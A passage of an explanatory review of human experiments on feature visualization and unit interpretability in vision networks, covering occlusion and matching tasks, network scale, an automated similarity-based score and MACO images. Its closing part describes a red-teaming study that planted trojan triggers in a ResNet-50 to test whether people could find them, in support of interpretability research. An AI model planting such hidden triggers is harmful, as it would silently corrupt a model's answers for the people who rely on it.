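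Participants who had seen exemplars agreed with one another most, on average. Average agreement was lowest among those who had seen synthetic images, with a kappa of 0.14, and was 0.28 among those without any references. The highest kappa in the whole comparison, 0.40, was between the participants with exemplars and the eye-movement rule.

Accuracy alone produces some agreement. If two people are each right on 67% of trials and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 56% of trials, a kappa of roughly 0.12. Agreement among people with synthetic images was barely higher, so their mistakes were largely unrelated. For two people who are right 60% of the time, the corresponding kappa is only 0.04, far below the 0.28 measured in the group without references. People in that group often made the same mistakes, as one would expect if many of them made similar assumptions about what matters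 in a photograph. Some trials were also harder for everybody, which raises agreement whatever strategy people use.

Synthetic images thus seem to have led people away from these shared assumptions in somewhat different directions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people extract more consistent information from natural images because they are more familiar with them. The finding casts doubt on the claim that a synthetic image isolates the cause of a unit's response. If it did so in a way people could understand, those who had seen the same nine images should have tended towards the same answer, but they agreed less than people who had seen no references.

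### Easy units, hard units and the size of the effect

Accuracy varied widely between units, but for most it was close to chance or just above it. A few units were much easier, such as one in the pooling branch of the second-to-last module, which seems to respond to a combination of yellow and black that is easy to spot in both the references and the query photographs. Accuracy was clearly below chance for one unit in the pooling branch of the second module, where neither the references nor the query photographs made clear what the unit responds to.

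For a given unit, the kind of reference usually made little difference. The group without references did well on much the same units, so a good part of what made a unit easy was already visible in the query photographs. Results also varied between the ten sets of photographs for the same unit, but some of that variation must be noise because only five workers per group answered each set.

The researchers suspected that trials would be easier when the two patches had very different effects. They measured this as the difference in activation between the two covered copies, divided by the activation for the intact photograph. This relative difference varied widely, even though every query photograph came from the top of its unit's ranking and every patch was in the best or worst position. Accuracy rose with this difference, more clearly in the pooling branch (rank correlation 0.49 across all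 conditions) than in the 3×3 branch. The pooling-branch correlation was 0.43 even for people without references. When covering one part of a photograph changes a unit's activation a lot, people can apparently often pick out that part without references.

### Visualizations, units or patches

The study found no evidence that the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gives people a better causal understanding than much simpler alternatives. This conclusion leaves open why the scores were so low.

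Synthetic images may not communicate causes to people. The direct comparison supports this, because the task removed the exemplars' advantage of resembling the correct answer and synthetic images still did not come out ahead. But every other kind of reference led to the same level of performance, so the limit may lie in the task or in the units. Blurred exemplars mark the most important region of each photograph, which is close to the information the task asks for, yet workers who spent nine seconds per trial on them still reached only 66%.

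*Don't trust your eyes* suggests that exemplars may have helped people more than synthetic images in both Tübingen studies because the two kinds of image take different paths through the network. That fits the matching results, including the online replication, but there is less to explain in the occlusion experiment, where crowd workers did equally well with both.

Choosing to explain single units may also have contributed to the poor results. If a unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, the nine references may show mostly cats while the query photograph contains a car, and images that maximally activate the unit won't help much in that trial. The experiment offers some indirect support for this, since even the photographs that most activate the hard unit looked incoherent as a group. But it tested only single units, and some of those were easy to predict, so it can't settle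 the question.

The patch is the weakest part of the design. The case that motivated the experiment was a unit that responds to a dog's eye, which a person might confuse with a unit that responds to the whole face. A patch covering 40% of the picture's width will hide both in many photographs. Someone who knows the unit detects eyes will then make the same prediction as someone who believes it detects faces, so more precise knowledge does not improve the score. The experiment may therefore have had little power to detect the advantage that supporters of synthetic images claim. A unit that responds to a texture spread across the whole picture creates a different problem, because no single patch removes much of the texture and the two copies activate the unit almost equally. The correct copy may also activate the unit more because its patch hides something that suppresses the unit, and the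 reference images gave no information about what suppresses it.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that activates a unit. They suggest that later studies use more complex interventions. Removing only the eyes from a face, or replacing them with something else, would test the causal claim much more precisely. Until then, the result is strong evidence that synthetic images don't make people noticeably better at predicting the effects of interventions in general, but only weak evidence against a benefit limited to finer interventions.

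The paper also calls for tests on more units, other networks and other visualization methods. Its main experiment covered 18 of the more than 5,000 channels in one network, and the whole project, including pilots, took 24,439 trials and more than 81 hours of participants' time. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reused the occlusion task to compare a newer kind of synthetic image with the older one on three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiment, notes that participants' accuracy depended on both the network and the kind of image they saw.

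## Nine networks compared, and harder test images

The first two Tübingen experiments tested people on a single network, InceptionV1, from 2014. Researchers have since built networks with many more weights and trained them on far more images. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, who had worked on both earlier studies, joined Thomas Klein to find out whether the units of these newer networks are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (NeurIPS 2023), they repeated the matching task on nine networks. They then made the task harder by taking the query images from less extreme parts of each unit's ranking.

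They had two reasons to think scale might help. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people also use. Larger networks also have more units, so they have less need to represent several features with the same units (superposition).

### Networks, units and participants

The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 differ from GoogLeNet mainly in the depth and width of their layers. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

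Two more networks had the same designs as ResNet-50 and ViT-B but different training data. They were trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match images with captions, on 400 million images instead of about one million. The ninth was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to the tiny changes to an image that fool ordinary classifiers.

The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. In most of the convolutional networks, they sampled from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of blocks. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the last layers of each Inception module, as in the earlier studies. If units at the end of a module are easier to understand than units inside it, this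 choice favoured GoogLeNet.

Crowd workers saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, as in the fullest layout of the laboratory study. They were asked which of the two central images better matched the references on the right, so the instructions called for a visual comparison. The references came from each unit's 180 most activating photographs in the ImageNet training set, and the correct answers came from the next 20. Because the training set has about 1.3 million photographs, these answers were even more extreme than in the laboratory.

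Each worker saw one network and one kind of reference image, and answered 40 real trials with feedback. With 63 workers per condition, 30 people judged each unit. The score for a single unit is therefore rough, with two standard errors of up to 18 points, but averages over 84 units are much more precise. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a 10-point difference between two networks, the size they considered practically relevant, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

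The researchers admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. Only 76,000 of the 133,310 recorded trials passed all the quality checks. Of the rejected trials, 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. The other 46,740, about a third of all those recorded, failed for reasons such as rushing, missing catch trials or needing too many attempts at the practice trials. The checks removed careless answers but also people who struggled to grasp the task, so the scores describe workers who understood it fairly quickly.

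### Making synthetic images comparable

The results of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method depend heavily on the number of optimization steps and the weight of the diversity term, which makes several images of the same unit differ from one another. Earlier researchers had tuned both settings for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the best values depend on the network and on the unit's place in it, and can differ between two units in the same layer. With fixed settings, a network could have scored badly only because its images were poorly made.

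They therefore set both values separately for each unit. The optimization ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient, averaged over a long stretch of steps, no longer shrank. To set the weight of the diversity term, they first recorded the highest activation that any photograph in the dataset produced. They then searched for the largest weight at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least that strongly. The search raised the weight tenfold at a time until the images no longer reached that activation, then narrowed the range in six more steps. One batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

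This procedure ensured that every synthetic image activated its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph, but not that the images were equally clear to people. The researchers say they could not revisit every choice in the method, and the remaining choices, such as how to shift and rotate the image between steps, also come from work on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet may therefore still have had some advantage.

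The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition because the standard procedure produced incoherent images for them. A published alternative produced intelligible images, but only by adding large amounts of noise, and the researchers considered this close to a random search for activating images.

### Little difference between networks

With exemplars, participants were right on about 80% of trials for every network, or 60% after correction for guessing. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse. On the paper's project page, the researchers write that GoogLeNet is "still more interpretable" than the eight other networks, but their tests support only the weaker claim that the newer networks' units were no easier to predict.

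Participants' scores with exemplars did not rise with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet either, which ranged from about 60% to about 85%. Scores with synthetic images fell as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that better classifiers may have less intelligible units, but only seven networks contributed to the trend, and the method for generating the images was first developed for one of the older ones. The results were much the same when the researchers ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resembled people's, which undermines one of their reasons for expecting scale to help.

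The two ResNet-50s share a design, as do the two ViT-Bs, so comparing the networks within each pair comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data. Training on 400 million images did not raise the average score, but it did change which layers were easier. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with asterisks for those that differ significantly from zero. The middle column relates a layer's depth to its average score with exemplars, and the last column relates each unit's score with exemplars to its score with synthetic images.

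| Network | Depth and score | Exemplar and synthetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37* |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.27* |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.39* | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46* |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31* |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not tested |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.64* | not tested |

Only the CLIP networks had units that were clearly easier to interpret in later layers. Since their overall averages were no higher, the researchers conclude that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. An experiment that sampled only late layers would have made scale look more helpful for interpretability.

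### Exemplars against synthetic images, again

Exemplars kept their advantage in all seven networks that had both conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the synthetic images for each unit.

The adversarially trained network was the most promising case for synthetic images. Because it resists small perturbations, the optimizer should have fewer meaningless fine patterns to exploit, and earlier researchers had argued that its images should therefore look more coherent. Participants with synthetic images scored substantially higher on this network than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly higher than on every other network except GoogLeNet. Exemplars still helped far more, so removing some of the meaningless patterns closed only part of the gap between synthetic images and exemplars.

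People couldn't always predict a unit from synthetic images even when they could predict it from photographs, as the last column of the table shows. Some of the low correlations must reflect noise, because each unit's score is based on only 30 answers per condition. The correlations were still significant in four of the networks, which suggests that some units are easier to predict with either kind of image.

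Participants also rated their confidence on every trial. For almost all networks, people who saw exemplars were more often right when they felt sure, but with synthetic images this held for at most two networks. People who saw synthetic images were less accurate and, for most networks, also had no reliable sense of when they were right, which matters for anyone who studies a unit outside an experiment.

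### Photographs from further down the ranking

All these scores come from the easiest questions the dataset could supply. To find out how much people learn about the rest of a unit's behaviour, the researchers repeated the experiment on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP-trained one with less extreme query images. They kept the same references but moved the correct answers to the 99th percentile of the unit's activations for the medium level, the 95th for hard and the 85th for very hard. The wrong answers seem to have moved in from the other end by the same amount, since the paper's activation plots mark the 5th and 15th percentiles as well as the 85th and 95th.

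Accuracy with exemplars fell at the medium level, a drop the researchers call "stark", and kept falling as the questions became harder. The paper shows these scores in a bar chart without printed values. The researchers meant to use the same units at every level but by mistake kept only 63 of 80 the same. They found the same pattern when they analysed those 63 alone.

The researchers tested synthetic images at only one harder level, and only on the ordinary ResNet-50, where accuracy fell close to chance. The paper is inconsistent about which level this was. Its text implies the 99th percentile, but the chart labels the condition "hard", which elsewhere in the paper means the 95th. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reported the near-chance result for the 95th percentile and did not include the 99th, so the result probably belongs to the 95th. If so, the study did not test synthetic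 images at the 99th.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs, but in a dataset of 1.3 million, about 13,000 rank above it. The references come from the top 180, and participants who learned what those have in common often could not apply it to a photograph at rank 13,000. Similarly, if someone looks at a unit's top nine images and concludes that it detects, say, dog heads, the label may be correct for the highest-ranked images but poorly predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph, which later layers of the network also receive.

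Nearly every unit's score fell at the harder levels, and a unit's score at the easy level poorly predicted how far it would fall. A researcher therefore can't select the units that look clearest and assume that people understand them across a wider range of images.

### Whether the harder questions were fair

The researchers raise an objection to their own test. A unit might behave one way for a small group of photographs that activate it extremely strongly and another way for the rest. References from the first group would then not help participants judge queries from the second, and low scores would show only that participants had received the wrong explanation. If a unit did behave in these two ways, a plot of its activations on all photographs should have a separate small peak at the upper end.

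They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units, and each plot had one peak and declined smoothly towards the extremes. They conclude that the harder queries belong to the same range of behaviour as the easy ones and that the test is fair.

This answer is only partly convincing. The 15 units come from GoogLeNet, while the harder tests used the two ResNets. More importantly, a single peak does not imply a single cause, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars can have a smooth distribution if the two kinds of photograph produce overlapping activations. The references also make up such a tiny share of the dataset that a separate group of that size would barely be visible in the plot. Showing participants references from the same percentile as the queries would be a more direct check. If their scores recovered, the unit would have a pattern that people can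 recognize at that level but that the usual references don't show.

Rare features cause a related difficulty. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs for each of its thousand classes. Suppose a unit responds to one class and nothing else that a person would recognize. Photographs of that class would fill only about the top 0.1% of the unit's ranking, so a query at the 99th percentile would show something else that activates the unit slightly. A participant who had identified the class perfectly would still have to guess. Participants could therefore score low on such a unit even if they understood the references, because a correct description of what activates it most strongly does not predict its weaker activations.

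The fall in scores is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict much of a unit's activity from its top images, and weaker evidence that they misread those images. The first finding matters more to a user who wants to know what a network will do with a new photograph.

### The assumption that one unit has one feature

The comparison assumes that networks store features in single units rather than in combinations of units. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that participants did better than chance, which would be surprising if single units meant nothing, but they accept that this does not exclude other arrangements. A unit that takes part in several patterns could still respond most strongly to some recognizable things, in which case participants would score well on easy questions and poorly on harder ones.

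The finding about scale has the same limit. A larger network might represent its features more clearly than a small one, but across combinations of units, and an experiment on single units would not detect the improvement. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel say it is theoretically possible that a better explanation method would reveal that these networks were interpretable all along, but they point out that they used the two most common methods and found no gain from scale with either. They therefore showed only that larger networks did not become easier to understand when common methods were applied to single units.

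### A public dataset of human answers

The researchers estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They hoped that a computer could learn to estimate how well people would understand a unit, and that developers could then train networks to score well on that estimate. To make this possible, they published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

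The dataset contains each participant's choice, confidence rating and response time, together with the query and reference images. It covers 767 units, 11 more than nine networks with 84 units each would give, and the paper does not explain the difference. Responses that failed the quality checks are in a separate file, for development and debugging. The first release, from July 2023, has just over 120,000 responses, slightly fewer than the final paper. About 69,000 of them passed the checks.

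The researchers first used the data to test whether activations alone could predict which units people find easy. They suspected that a unit would be easier if its activation were concentrated in one part of the image, since people could then see what it responds to. They measured the contrast within each unit's activation map and found no reliable relationship with its score (rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.14).

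They also expected units that respond to few images to be easier, because such units probably detect something specific. They measured the share of photographs that produced no positive activation anywhere in a unit's map. Its correlation with the score reached 0.40 in the CLIP-trained ResNet but was −0.10 in WideResNet. They concluded that neither property explains why units within the same network differ so much. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later used the images themselves, instead of the units' activations, to build an automated score that correlates well with these human answers.

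## Replacing participants with an image-similarity score

Activation patterns had failed to predict which units people find easy. In their next paper, accepted at NeurIPS in 2024, Zimmermann and Brendel worked with David Klindt of Stanford University to replace the participants with a program. On each trial, the program measures how much the two query photographs resemble the reference images and converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly. The researchers call the average of these probabilities for a unit its Machine Interpretability Score, and the share of correct choices by people its human interpretability score.

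The program was meant to save time and money. An earlier comparison of nine networks using crowd workers had cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample of units. The researchers then used the program to test every unit in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost more than a billion dollars with people. The program took less than an hour per network on average, on one graphics processor. Researchers who study language models want similar savings, and according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, they usually have another language model predict activations from a one-sentence description.

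### From similarities to a score

The program performs the matching test from the nine-network study, using exemplars as references. For each unit, it completes 20 trials built from the 200 photographs at each end of the unit's ranking.

To compare two photographs, the program uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that Stephanie Fu and colleagues published in 2023. DreamSim passes each image through several existing vision networks, which turn it into a long list of numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. DreamSim's designers adjusted the networks to agree with people's judgements. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), which uses the measure to study image generators, they did this with around 20,000 triplets of synthetic images for which people had judged which images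 were more alike. DreamSim responds to layout, pose and content as well as to colour and texture.

Let *q⁺* be the query that activates the unit strongly, *q⁻* the one that activates it weakly, and *E⁺* and *E⁻* the two sets of references. The program first averages the similarity *f* between a query and the nine images in a set:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

It then works out how much closer each query is to the strongly activating references than to the weakly activating ones:

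$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If Δ(*q⁺*) is larger than Δ(*q⁻*), the program favours the correct photograph. A sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns the margin into a probability, with a margin of zero giving 50%:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{0.16}\right)$$

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over the 20 trials.

The formula in the published paper and its earlier versions multiplies the margin by 0.16, but the calculation must in effect divide by 0.16 to produce the published results. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 gives a probability of at most 65%. The researchers report averages of 99% for the easiest units, which division produces at a margin of about 0.74.

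The researchers chose the value 0.16, the only number they fitted, by matching the range of the human scores on a random 5% of the units that people had judged. On a single trial, this value affects the program's confidence but never which photograph it favours, so the fitting can't account for much of the agreement with people described below.

### A worked example

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' faces. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented trial has three references of each kind instead of nine.

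| Query photograph | Similarity to strongly activating references | Average | Similarity to weakly activating references | Average | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a garden (correct) | 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mountain lake | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The margin is 0.30 − (−0.08) = 0.38. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.4, which the sigmoid converts to 91%. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would have given 52%, close to chance despite the clear difference. Part of the margin comes from the lake's resemblance to the weakly activating references, so elimination helps the program, as it helped some participants.

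On another trial, the correct photograph might show a dog half hidden behind a fence and resemble the references slightly less than the wrong photograph does. A margin of −0.05 gives 42%. If half of the unit's trials were like the first and half like the second, its score would be 67%.

The score depends on the size of the margins as well as on how often the program favours the right photograph. If the margin were 0.05 on all 20 trials, the program would favour the right photograph every time, but the unit would score only 58%. A unit that responds to a small detail in otherwise varied photographs could score low because its margins are small, even though a person who spotted the detail would answer every question correctly.

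### Agreement with people

The researchers first compared the program with the human answers collected for the nine-network study. The machine and human scores, averaged over all the units in a condition, had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.94. With synthetic reference images and the same settings, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.88.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds. It covers 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks were tested in several settings. People's scores hardly differed between networks on the standard questions, so much of the spread in scores probably comes from the settings with harder questions. A program can reproduce that spread without being able to rank the networks. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did just as well across the conditions, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

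Individual units are a more demanding test. Across them, the machine score's correlation with the human score was 0.80 using DreamSim, 0.70 using DISTS and about 0.5 using LPIPS. Each human score rests on only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated from simulated answers that the resulting noise limits the correlation to about 0.82. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they also sorted the units into 20 equal groups by machine score and averaged the human scores within each group. This removes most of the noise, and the correlation rose to 0.99. The machine score therefore reproduces nearly all the differences between units that these data can reveal, and detecting an improvement would require more answers from people.

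### Units chosen before the experiment

Agreement with existing answers could partly reflect peculiarities of that dataset, so the researchers also made predictions about units that nobody had tested. They computed the score for all remaining units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest-scoring units had an average score of 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 crowd workers took the usual matching test on these units.

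People scored significantly higher on the easiest units than on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study, and significantly lower on the hardest. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values. Machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.85 across the new units.

This is the best evidence for the score. By picking the extremes out of thousands of units, the researchers risked picking units on which the program was wrong, but that evidently happened seldom. The selection also widens the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, so the 0.85 doesn't prove that the program did better here than on the random units. The researchers call the test causal, but it is more accurately a prediction made in advance, since they chose among existing units and did not change anything inside a network.

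### A survey of 835 networks

The researchers used the score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored similarly across networks, and networks differed mainly in how many units scored barely above chance. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. This agrees with the nine-network study's suggestion that better classifiers may have less intelligible units.

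The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. Its average score was above chance before training, when its units appeared on visual inspection to depend heavily on colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first round, then declined while accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

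These findings hold for people only if the score remains accurate for networks on which nobody has checked it. Other researchers have since applied it to cases further from the original test. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses it on recorded biological neurons and on three small language models, for which word similarity replaces image similarity. The word similarities come from GPT-2 small, which is also one of the three models, so the scores for that model are not independent of it.

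### Matching pictures or understanding units

Once the photographs are ranked, the program doesn't use the network under study. It compares whole images without any hypothesis about what a unit detects, so it can't separate what causes an activation from what accompanies it. Yet it predicts people's accuracy on a unit almost as well as the noise allows. This suggests that people may also succeed largely by matching pictures, and that a high score on the task need not mean they understand what the unit computes. The researchers don't draw this inference. They present the similarity score as a cheap substitute for measuring how well people understand units.

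The task instructions support the inference because they asked participants which query matched the references better, which is what DreamSim measures. If people often noticed small shared details that a comparison of whole images misses, many units would have high human scores and low machine scores, but the correlation suggests there are few such units.

The evidence that people do the task by matching pictures is still indirect. People and the program could score well on the same units for different reasons. When a unit responds to something distinctive, its top photographs usually look alike, so the program will score well by resemblance, while people may score well by working out what the unit responds to. The validation also compares averages per unit, which hide individual choices. Researchers could use the public dataset to check whether people tend to pick the wrong photograph on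 the same trials as the program. If they did so much more often than expected from the unit's overall difficulty, the case for picture matching would be stronger.

The best reply to the inference is that people do match pictures, but this is not a problem. Someone who notices that nine photographs all contain a curved dark edge, and picks the query with the same edge, has learned something true about the unit. Generalizing from examples always relies on some sense of similarity. DreamSim is built from networks trained on huge numbers of images and tuned on human judgements, and cruder measures predicted the scores of individual units less well. If the task requires this much knowledge of what pictures contain, it involves more than mere matching. On this view, recognizing the shared pattern is the understanding that a researcher wants from reference images, and the program shows only that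 a machine can recognize it too.

The reply is convincing when the photographs share one obvious property and the goal is to pick out other photographs from the top of the ranking. It is weaker when they share several properties, because the matching task rarely requires anyone to decide which property matters. The reply also does not cover the rest of a unit's behaviour. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) gives the example of a supposed banana detector that also responds to duck bills. If the 200 photographs at the top of its ranking all showed bananas, people and program would both score close to 100%, but the photographs would not help either of them predict the response to duck bills.

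Several later scores are explicitly designed to measure resemblance between images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score that is high when the images that strongly activate a neuron look alike. To validate it, the researchers showed people two sets of images and asked which was more uniform. The answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. The researchers conclude that the score matches human perception of similarity. Their experiment directly supports this claim, which is more modest than claiming that the score measures understanding.

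Researchers could separate the two explanations by using DreamSim to find pairs of photographs that are equally similar to the references but activate the unit very differently. The program would score about 50% on such pairs, so people who scored higher would have to be using something that whole-image similarity leaves out. A stricter test would use wrong answers that resemble the references more than the right answers do, such as a photograph of a dog with its eyes closed for a unit that responds to eyes. People who only matched pictures would then score below chance.

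Asking participants a different question would also help. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), people predict where in a new image a feature will activate, which an overall similarity between two images can't answer. Studies could also measure whether explanations help people find and repair a model's errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this separately from whether explanations help people predict the model's behaviour.

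Among the single-unit studies, the occlusion experiment comes closest to such a test, because overall resemblance helped little there. Crowd workers shown exemplars did much worse on it than on the matching task. We would expect this drop if they had relied on resemblance, but the large patch or the lack of weakly activating references could also have caused it.

Which explanation is right matters most for the researchers' hope of training networks to score highly. They warn that this could produce networks that score well but whose inner workings remain obscure, and that people might wrongly trust these networks because of their scores. If the score mainly reflects resemblance, training could raise it by making the photographs at the top of each unit's ranking look more alike, without making the unit's response to any other photograph easier to predict.

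## Newer synthetic images, planted triggers and misleading pictures

Tuning the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert for each unit did not close the gap between synthetic images and exemplars, but a different method might. Several groups have since built new methods, and a few have tested the resulting images on people. It is also possible that better methods won't help, because an image that maximizes a unit's activation may reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs.

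### Fixing the magnitudes and moving the waves

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each made of light and dark stripes with a particular width and direction. Every wave has a magnitude, which is the contrast of its stripes, and a phase, which is their position. The 2017 method works with waves instead of pixels and lets the optimizer change both magnitude and phase. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Thomas Fel and colleagues argue that this freedom spoils the images for recent networks. They averaged the magnitudes over synthetic images for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and compared them with the average for ImageNet photographs. The optimizer had put far more contrast into the finest stripes than photographs contain. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

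Their method, MACO, removes the freedom. It sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *r* stands for the fixed magnitudes and *φ* for the phases, and *F*⁻¹ adds the waves into a picture. MACO averages the activation *a* over random transformations *τ*. Changing only the phases is enough to draw shapes, because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The picture has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail at every step, so MACO needs no penalty for unnatural images, and it uses only two random transformations (added noise and random crops) where the older method used ten. An optional mask makes the regions that mattered least to the optimization transparent.

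Fel and colleagues first compared the images with automated scores, and MACO did better on all of them. For example, when they made images for the classes of a ResNet, VGG16, a separate classifier, assigned 90% of the MACO images to the intended class and 20% of the older ones. Such scores measure whether an image looks like a photograph of the right thing. The researchers warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on. In their tests, removing the mask, the crops and the noise raised the class activation from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs.

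### The occlusion task with whole classes

In September 2023 the same researchers tested the images on people, using the task where participants choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. They recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed data from 174 of them. One group saw the older synthetic images, another saw MACO images with the transparency mask, a third saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no references. Each reference display held four images. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer).

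The researchers dropped 17 people for scoring significantly below chance. Even if all 191 participants had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so some probably misread the question. Dropping people because of their scores can distort a comparison if more of them come from one group than another.

Unlike the original task, this one used units from the output layer, so each unit stood for a class such as broccoli, hot dog or Nile crocodile. Zimmermann and colleagues had placed the second patch where it left the activation highest, but in a pilot with 42 people this usually put it on the background, and participants without references were right on 83% of trials. Fel's group therefore used the second patch to cover a different object in the photograph, or another part of the same object.

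They report the results as differences in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Compared with no references, MACO raised the log odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it. Both versions were also significantly better than the older images, by 0.43 and 0.66. By subtraction, the older images raised the log odds by about 0.26 compared with no references, which was not significant. If people without references scored 60%, for example, the older images would bring them to about 66%, and MACO to 75% with the mask or 79% without.

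Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and the older method does not. Their claim about the older method is too strong, because a non-significant gain of 0.26 does not show that there was no gain. In the original occlusion experiment, the gain from synthetic images works out at 0.30 in log odds. The two experiments used different units and patches, but both suggest that the older images help a little.

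MACO's advantage is more secure, but the choice of units limits what it means. Someone who recognizes broccoli in the synthetic images only has to pick the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. The study therefore tested whether people could recognize objects in the images, and with MACO they could. Participants did not have to work out an unnamed pattern inside the network, which was the harder problem in the earlier experiments. No group saw exemplars, so the study cannot show whether better synthetic images now help as much as photographs. The vision transformer, the newest of the three designs, remained the hardest to predict. *Sparks of Explainability* proposes a parallel study that replaces single units with learned directions, which combine many neurons.

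Later human tests of new methods have moved away from prediction. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another kind of synthetic image and tests it with 58 participants on three tasks. Participants rated how well an image fitted a given word, rated how well an image of an inner neuron fitted that neuron's exemplars, and described an image in a word or short phrase. The researchers scored the descriptions for similarity, and *VITAL*'s median was more than 0.2 higher. They note that naming the class biases the first task and that showing exemplars in the second encourages a visual match. The free descriptions are the most informative, because a participant who sees nothing in the image has no options to choose from. But a person can describe an image well without being able to predict what the network will do. *VITAL* also did best in an appendix test that follows an earlier multiple-choice protocol.

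In 2026, Colin and colleagues showed participants a synthetic image with exemplars and heatmaps marking where the feature occurs, then asked them to click where it would appear in a new photograph. This is closer to how researchers use these images, but the scores can't be attributed to any one part of the display.

### A behaviour with a known cause

In all the single-unit experiments, the researchers knew which photograph activated a unit more but not why. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50 so that they would know the cause. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. A person then had to use synthetic images to find the trigger.

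To plant a rule, the researchers altered a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes over the data. They planted twelve rules with three kinds of trigger:

- Four used a patch. A small picture of a clownfish, pasted anywhere in a photograph, made the network answer "albatross".
- Four used a style. When the researchers redrew a photograph of a piggy bank in the style of jellybeans, the network answered "ruler".
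- Four used an object that occurs naturally. The researchers relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork, and the network learned to call such pictures cicadas.

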